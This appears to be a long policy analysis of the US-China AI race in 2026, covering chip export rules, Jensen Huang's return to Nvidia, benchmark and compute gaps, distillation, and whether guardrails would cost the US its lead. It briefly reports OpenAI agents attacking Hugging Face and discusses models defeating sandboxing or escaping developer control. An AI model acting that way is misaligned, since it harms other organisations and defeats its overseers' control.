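In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a license for the H20 as well. The company had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the rule, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration allowed Nvidia and its rival AMD to sell to China again, as PC Gamer reported. Under terms set in August, the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

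The Chinese government then questioned the security of the H20 and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In December 2025 Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in exchange for a 25% fee. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had warned that selling Nvidia's chips to China could erode America's lead in AI, and the deal drew criticism from both parties. In January 2026 the Commerce Department added conditions. Nvidia may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it sells to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and buyers must show that they will not use them for military purposes.

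The trade stayed small. By late February 2026 the government had approved limited quantities of the H200, but Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them. Chinese regulators later mostly blocked the deal, according to The News International.

Trump described the policy in a CNBC interview on November 23, which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He said Nvidia could sell "the 200s and older" but not the Blackwell, the generation after the H200. He called the older chips "semi-obsolete" and thought there was little market for them.

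### Dependence or a smaller lead?

In the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), Ron Wright, co-founder of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry coalition, argues for selling older chips to China. He thinks the 2022 export controls backfired because they led China to push harder for self-sufficiency. Chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, now power major training systems there. Chinese developers also learned to build competitive models with fewer resources, and by 2025 they had released more than 1,500 large language models, about 40% of the world's total.

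Wright's larger point is that reliance on a chip is hard to undo, because developers write tools for the chips they have and governments buy what works with those tools. Chinese cloud companies have committed roughly $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027 and often undercut American prices abroad. If Chinese chips become the standard in China and then in other countries, the United States loses the market, the revenue that pays for Nvidia's research, and some leverage over Beijing. Wright still wants to withhold the most advanced chips from China. Sacks argued similarly in 2025 that cutting off the H20 would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

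The case against selling chips to China starts from the country's shortage of compute. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and so does running one for millions of users, so a shipment of H200s lets a Chinese lab do more of both. Chinese developers who have learned to work efficiently with limited compute would get even better results with more chips.

The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. If Chinese companies could get all the Huawei chips they wanted, American sales would take customers from Huawei and slow its progress, as Wright hopes. But as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it loses little from Nvidia's sales, and China ends up with more computing power. The situation in 2026 was closer to this second case, which favors the critics, at least in the short run.

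Beijing's behavior is also a problem for the argument about dependence. Its regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 and mostly blocked the H200, so they evidently see the danger of relying on an American supplier and are willing to forgo chips to avoid it. Wright could reply that they learned this from the export controls. He may be right, but selling them older chips now would not change their minds. By restricting purchases, the regulators have also limited the harm that critics feared, which was that the chips would help China catch up.

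Trump's offer of H200 chips to China fits badly with his reason for refusing guardrails. He accused people who wanted to slow AI down of pleasing China, but a Chinese lab would benefit far more from a shipment of H200s than from an American law on incident reporting.

### Resignation and return

On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, but gave no reason. According to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, he left after news reports of extramarital affairs, one with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. On an earnings call on November 17, the board's chair, Harvey Jones, insisted that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

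In the six days before Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, the company's shares dropped sharply, and Elon Musk and many other technology executives campaigned for him. Trump joined them on Sunday, November 22, writing that reinstating Huang would be "the best thing for the company" and for the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board voted unanimously to do so the next day. Nvidia said it had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Its shares were up by roughly a third at midday.

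Trump took credit for Jensen Huang's return, telling CNBC that he had been talking to the board "directly and indirectly" and that his administration had given the board the assurance about national security it asked for. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* also credits him with creating the conditions for the return. Nvidia confirmed in its statement that the government's assurance mattered, but shareholders and employees were also pressing the board, and it is hard to say whether it would have held out against Huang's return without Trump.

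Trump's reasoning was the same as in September, but now Huang himself was the asset that America must not lose. Trump said that losing "the brain power of somebody like Jensen" would be a far bigger threat than anything in the reports. His interviewer asked about a *New York Times* report that the woman had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Trump answered, "Who isn't in contact?" He had been much quicker to suspect Chinese influence among opponents of data centers.

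He also wrote that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls. When Huang returned, Nvidia had a new board committee on national security and exports and was looking for a chief compliance officer. Nolan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened a civil investigation into whether the company's disclosures had misled investors.

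## How far ahead of China is the United States?

Trump claimed that the United States was leading "by a lot" but did not say by what measure. The answer varies widely depending on whether one compares the two countries' best models, computing power, chips, electricity supply, the price of using their models or the number of people who use them. People in Washington usually mean the capability of the best models and give the gap in months. In June 2026 David Sacks put it at six to nine months.

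### How researchers turn test scores into months

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that researchers give to many models. If an American model scored 70% on a benchmark in March, and the first Chinese model to match it came out in November, China was eight months behind on that benchmark. But one benchmark is a poor guide to overall ability, so researchers combine results from many benchmarks into a single score.

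The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, uses a method from the psychology of exams. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results.

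In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date, fitting a line to each group and measuring how far apart in time the lines were. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

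The research group Epoch AI has a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 145. That is between the scores of two American models released earlier that year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144, released in March) and OpenAI's o3 (147, released in April). By this measure, Kimi K2 Thinking was about six and a half to seven and a half months behind.

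No American model exactly matched Kimi K2 Thinking's score, so anyone measuring the gap has to choose which of two American models to count from. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one choice overstates the gap and the other understates it, and prefers to fit smooth lines, as CAISI does.

### The estimates for 2026

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that led the index in those years was American. Sacks's figure of six to nine months fits this record and CAISI's result well.

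Other organizations give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), the same month CAISI measured an eight-month gap. Both can be right, because the best models have similar scores near the top of easier tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind, which is a good reason to prefer tests that a developer did not select and could not have trained on.

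The percentages are more useful for showing a trend. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before it began to close. It fell to 9% in May 2026 and a record low of 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The drop came after GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, topped a global ranking for agentic coding. By October the gap had fallen to around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Chinese state owns China Daily, so the newspaper has a reason to promote a small gap, but its figure is consistent with the downward trend Bloomberg found.

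China's best models are mostly *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. From January to about May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. A Mozilla report also found a four-month gap for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

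Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, made the gap look smaller still. In tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports these results and quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who thought K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the gap was six to eight months. On Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better, K3 tied with Sol for text and ranked above Sol and Fable 5 for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

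That July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, reported a much larger gap in hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run code of their choice on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 managed it in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

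In October Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which overtook both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that it ranked fourth, three points behind the best American model, and that DeepSeek came second in a cybersecurity ranking.

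By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American labs had probably released better models in the meantime, although a change in the index could have the same effect. The gap will look smaller just after a Chinese launch than just after an American one. On another index, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American closed model. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5, so a large American company can also trail the leaders by months.

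Since the spring, most estimates that measure the American lead in months have put it between three and eight. Sacks's figure was reasonable given the evidence in June, but by autumn it looked a little high for publicly released models.

### How much computing power does China have?

China is much further behind in compute. The clearest case study is of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in the country. Huawei does not publish how many chips it has there, so *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the number from satellite images.

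Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which the building must remove. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, looked at the type, size and number of cooling units on each roof and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that the power available to the computers inside. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. That left four buildings with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapor above a tower and the colored blur of moving fans suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

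Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and estimated that the Horinger campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a common unit. The campus had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

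The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will not reach 141,000 until early 2028.

China could make up for smaller data centers by having more of them, but Cottier and Bye searched its main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total compute in two ways. The first counts chips, including smuggled ones and those that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The second works backward from how much computing Chinese AI services seem to need and comes to 2.8 million, though the article acknowledges that this involves a good deal of guessing. If these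 figures are about right, Colossus 2 alone has around 40% as much compute as all of China.

The gap in chip production is larger still. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

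Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in performance per dollar than in performance per chip. On paper, an Nvidia B300 gives about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as Huawei's best chip, and the two may be roughly equal in how much data they can move per dollar. Huawei also connects hundreds of its weaker chips into one system, which helps a company that can get enough of them. But Chinese demand has outrun supply, and Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

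### Electricity, and DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

Electricity is China's strong point. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge construction program, including floating wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building, that could help China narrow the gap. Cheap, plentiful power partly makes up for inefficient chips because a company can run more of them, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

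The United States will still have more data center capacity than China at the end of 2026, with 56 gigawatts against just over 24, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). These figures cover data centers of every kind, and the American lead is much smaller than in the chip figures. If China solves its chip problem, it may be able to power new AI data centers faster than the United States can. This possibility is the best support for Trump's complaint about towns that refuse data centers.

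Chinese labs are also learning to do without Nvidia. In December 2026 DeepSeek reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a competitive model. Training such a model is harder than running it, since tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible, along with leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems. It treats training a frontier model entirely on Chinese hardware as an open question.

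Some of the best Chinese models still depend on American chips. Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any, and the rented chips were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this loophole with a rule requiring a license to supply American chips to a foreign data center that offers Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

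Unnamed insiders expect the rule to delay new Chinese models. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now need until early 2027 or later. The time between Moonshot's top models could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. If these forecasts are right, the shortage of computing power will widen the gap in capability during 2027.

### Why can a follower stay so close?

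China is only months behind despite having so little compute, partly because repeating a result takes far less compute than achieving it first. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about a hundredth of the training compute of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released four months earlier and which scored only two points higher. The Grok figure is speculative, and Grok 4 is an extreme case. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher.

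A follower can save money by reading what others publish. DeepSeek, for example, has described how it reduced the memory a model needs to keep track of a long document or conversation. According to the anonymous blog insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), DeepSeek's first model needed 389 gigabytes for every million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and V4.1 Flash needs less than one. This reduction lets a lab with few chips serve many more customers. The blog also accuses American labs of adopting DeepSeek's methods without credit. It offers little proof, but published research helps the leader as well as its followers.

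Open-weight models save even more work, because a developer can start from a finished model and improve it. They also put pressure on prices. Moonshot charged far less for K3 than American labs did for competing models, according to Axios. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

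*Distillation* is the most disputed route. A lab sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This spares the lab much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused Chinese labs of distilling Claude. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a November Reuters report that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out. If the report is accurate, Moonshot still finds distillation worthwhile, which counts against the claim on insufferable.dev that the days of "mindless distilling" are over.

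It is harder to say how much capability Chinese labs gain from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did well on general rankings but badly at hacking. That is plausible, since a copied model would learn most about the kinds of questions its makers had asked the original model, but K3's makers may also have cared more about coding than about hacking. American labs tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time as Washington restricted rented chips, so nobody can yet tell how much each contributed to the delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi's next model. The American labs also have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' success to copying.

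tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese labs could do alone, with their own chips, researchers and data, from what they get from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, espionage and training materials bought from American suppliers as well as distillation. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and because American labs can do something about it. The distinction also affects what a slowdown would do to the gap, since a lab that learns from American models has less to learn when those models stop improving.

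### What the public comparisons leave out

These capability estimates compare only models that outsiders can test. The leading American labs have stronger, unreleased models that they use for their own research. For example, no public ranking would have included the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. If a lab keeps its best model to itself for several months, its real lead is that much longer than its lead in the rankings. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but they have less compute to build stronger ones in secret.

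A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much progress happens in a month. If Amodei is right that progress has sped up drastically since the summer, a six-month lead in late 2026 is a bigger advantage than it was in 2024. Compute matters too. If two labs have equally good models, the one with enough compute to run ten times as many copies is more powerful, because it can set more agents to work on research or on attacking and defending networks.

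The United States does not have the kind of lead in AI use, models, investment or research that it has in chips. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million users a month, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Public use is difficult to compare, partly because anyone can run open-weight models, in which Chinese companies lead, without reporting it. Stanford's index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, and shows far more private investment in the United States, while China publishes more of the most important research papers.

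### Which measures support "by a lot"?

Trump is right that the United States leads China by "a lot" in compute and chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's annual chip output is about 25 times Huawei's, and China is unlikely to close that gap this decade. He is wrong about electricity, and there is little evidence of a large American lead in price or everyday use. His claim matters most for the capability of publicly released models, where the American lead is three to eight months. That is hard to describe as "a lot" when a Chinese lab can produce a new flagship model in about six months.

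The unreleased models are the best argument for a larger lead in capability, but outsiders cannot check how much better they are. Trump may have seen classified assessments that support his claim, but he did not mention any, and his adviser's figure of six to nine months is close to what the public evidence showed at the time.

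## Would guardrails cost the United States its lead?

The best publicly available American models are only three to eight months ahead of China's, so a rule that delayed American labs by six months could use up most or all of that lead. Trump assumed that guardrails in general would do this. That depends on what a rule delays, because a lab can publish a test report without slowing its research.

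### What each kind of guardrail delays

A duty to disclose mainly takes staff time to run the tests, write incident reports and answer evaluators' questions. If, for illustration, this occupied fifty people who cost $500,000 each per year, the total would be $25 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold Anthropic proposed in June, and a far smaller share for the biggest labs. Training continues in the meantime, so the lab loses time only if those fifty people would otherwise have been improving its models, or if the tests use chips that its researchers wanted.

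A wait before release costs a lab more, because it cannot sell a model that it has finished. But unless the rule forbids it, the lab's researchers can still use that model to help build the next one. A 30-day test might therefore delay customers' access by 30 days without delaying the lab's progress on capability. It could even slow down a Chinese lab that relies on distillation, because that lab could not query the new model until its release.

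Trump treated delays before release as a threat to the U.S. lead in AI. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an executive order that would have had the government test powerful models 90 days before their release. He said he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). Two weeks later he signed a version with a voluntary 30-day test.

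Rules that apply before training, or before a lab uses a model internally, affect capability itself. In November, Amodei proposed that labs complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones, so it would have to continue that research with an older model.

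A lasting slowdown in AI research would reduce the US lead the most. The government could impose one by capping the computing power that labs use for it. Parrack (2026) addresses this sort of rule in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, which defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI.

Amodei prefers checkpoints based on capability. For example, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a model that can defeat common *sandboxing*, the software that confines a program during testing, would need certified alignment properties before release. Nobody can say in advance how much a checkpoint would slow a lab down. It would cause almost no delay if alignment research has kept up, but it could hold a model back for years if nobody knows how to make the model pass.

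### How long would the lead last?

Let L be the American lead in months, and let f be the fraction by which a rule slows American progress. If China's pace stays the same, China makes one month of progress each month while the United States makes 1 − f months. The lead shrinks by f months every month, so it lasts L/f months.

| Cut in American pace (f) | Three-month lead lasts | Eight-month lead lasts |
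|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 80 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 32 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 16 months |
| 100% (a full stop) | 3 months | 8 months |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured f for any of the proposed guardrails. China would take more than six years to close an eight-month US lead under a 10% cut, but only 16 months under a 50% cut.

A single 30-day test delays a lab by at most one month, and only if all research stops while it runs. If a lab trained a new flagship model every six months and had to stop work for 30 days each time, its pace would fall by about a sixth. An eight-month lead would then take four years to disappear.

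The same arithmetic is awkward for Amodei, who hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research. If China does not slow down, a one-year delay would leave the United States four to nine months behind.

The formula also assumes that the two countries progress equally fast when nobody interferes. Parrack, who works at the research organization Forethought, thinks American labs would progress faster. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. By that estimate, American labs could cut their pace by 47% and still match China's. But if American labs had been progressing almost twice as fast, the gap in capability should have widened for years. By most measures it has not, probably because Chinese labs save so much work by copying.

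Copying undermines the assumption that China's pace is independent of America's. If a share k of Chinese progress comes from following American labs, through distillation or published research, then a US slowdown by a fraction f slows China by k times f. A lead of L months would then last L/(f(1 − k)) months. If k is one half, an eight-month lead would last 32 months under a 50% slowdown, compared with 16 months if there were no copying. The value of k is unknown, and it would probably fall during a long slowdown, because Chinese labs with less to copy would put more effort into their own experiments.

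### The "FDA for AI"

David Sacks made the best-known argument against guardrails in June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. "If you try to have an FDA for AI," he said, "I think we could lose this AI race to China." According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he added that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts."

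The comparison with drug approval is strong. The Food and Drug Administration has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it in the United States. It aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, after trials that usually take years. A ten-month review of a frontier model would last longer than the lead Sacks described, at least for models on the market.

Regulators also have a reason to be slow, because they will be blamed if they approve a dangerous model, while few people will notice what is lost when a harmless one arrives six months late. Amodei's proposal would make such delays possible by letting an agency increase the 60-to-90-day wait "substantially."

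The formula above treats every month alike, but time may become more valuable as AI takes over AI research. A lab that automated its research first would start to improve faster than its rivals, and a lead of a few weeks at that moment could grow into a very large one. A country that slowed down just before then could lose far more than the table suggests. But Amodei thinks this is also when people are most likely to lose control of AI, which would make it the worst time to be careless.

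Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win the race either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. If the law requires a developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, the developer can't publish its parameters, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. China already leads in open-weight models. Users downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese models, three billion times in six months.

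In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, adds that American technology companies became dominant after decades of light-touch policy. Swanson shares Vance's worry about regulatory capture, in this case at the expense of open-weight developers, and points out that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to fight them off. The incident is a good example of why a country might want strong open models of its own.

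People who expect the race to decide everything consider even a small loss of the U.S. lead unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter," according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

Sacks's warning is a convincing case against a slow agency that must approve every model, and Leavy's is a convincing case against any rule that makes open release impossible. Neither is a reason to reject a duty to report incidents. Sacks said only that "some people" want to go as far as an FDA. In the same interview, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and said he was open to evidence of a real problem.

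In September, neither Amodei in his essay nor OpenAI in its list asked for an agency on the FDA's scale. But Anthropic already wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases, and in November Amodei extended this to training runs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports this power but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. Sacks could fairly reply that such disputes turn a 30-day review into a ten-month one.

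### How do Amodei and Altman answer the China argument?

Amodei accepts much of Trump's argument. He wrote in September that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). He thinks that labs associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take the alignment risks that American labs are trying to avoid. If they did so and avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore concludes that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. He thinks they can use that lead to make time for safety, while Trump wants to keep all of it.

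Because the lead is small, Amodei also wants to widen it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. In November he returned to the subject and backed three bills. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says he argued that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He still opposes a full stop because, he writes, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

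In his September essay, Amodei nevertheless writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI," which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. The claim is plausible for commercial advantage, since no American lab gains on another if they all slow down together. But slowing down would shrink the country's lead over China unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back by as much, so the claim depends on those other parts of his plan succeeding.

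In his first post endorsing the essay, Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the post. ABC News quotes the post in which he called pacing worthwhile despite its drawbacks, where he wrote that "American competitive pressure" must not let capabilities "get ahead of alignment and monitoring."

Altman's wording fits the rivalry among American companies better than the rivalry with China, for which he wanted the government's help with international coordination. It is an incomplete answer to Trump, because the two men disagree about whether the current pace is reckless. But Altman is right that competition alone can't settle the matter, because building a model before China does is no advantage if the model would escape its developer's control.

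The lab employees who signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), acknowledge the problem more openly than either executive. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei is too optimistic about what a domestic slowdown can achieve. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. But he accepts that competition with China limits how long a pause could last. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

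Parrack argues that the American lead in compute matters more than the lead people are worrying about. He puts the compute advantage at about nine to one and expects it to become more important as AI systems do more of the work. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China to run AI systems for businesses and the military. Guardrails on models do not reduce the supply of chips, so this advantage would survive a slower schedule. It might not survive a failure of export controls, which Parrack lists among the objections to his argument. It would also be of little help if Chinese models became so much better that American companies could not compete by running more copies of their own.

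### Security rules and stolen models

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A thief could therefore close much of a lead overnight without repeating the research. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal the models. Citing a 2024 report by RAND, a research organization, he argues that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves from a determined government and would probably need help.

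China has a long record of stealing technology from American companies. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) traced Chinese cyber operations back more than twenty years. In one of them, Operation Aurora, Chinese hackers took intellectual property from major American technology companies in 2009. Lohn also recalled hopes that China might agree to stop hacking for commercial gain, which were later disappointed.

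A security requirement can therefore slow a lab down and still preserve more of the lead than it uses up. Suppose better security delays a lab by one month and a theft would erase an eight-month lead. The requirement is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 12.5 percentage points. A real theft would probably erase somewhat less than the whole lead, since the thief would get neither America's chips nor the know-how to build the next model. The requirement would then have to lower the chance of theft by more than 12.5 points to justify the same delay.

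Someone who cares only about beating China therefore has good reason to support one guardrail, the stronger cybersecurity that OpenAI has asked Congress to require. Embedded evaluators are a harder case, because each additional person with an employee's access gives spies another possible way in. Security checks like those for the lab's own staff would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### What have existing laws cost?

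California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law does not take effect until January 2027, though labs have already had to prepare for it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure their models.

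The California and European laws mostly require staff time, and neither limits how fast a lab may train. Few hard figures exist on how much they have delayed development, but any effect on the overall pace is hard to see. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in the fall of 2026, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic was subject to both laws at the time. It might have moved faster still without them, but it would be surprising if they had slowed it much.

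Europe also provides an example of a delayed release that did not slow AI development. Apple kept its new AI features off iPhones in the European Union until the spring of 2025, citing a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Meanwhile, it continued to develop the features and sell them elsewhere. European customers had to wait longer for the features, which is a valid objection to such rules but has little to do with competition with China.

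The Trump administration took a harsher step in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 the following month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still scored higher on general tests. The United States evidently kept its lead in capability despite the lost sales.

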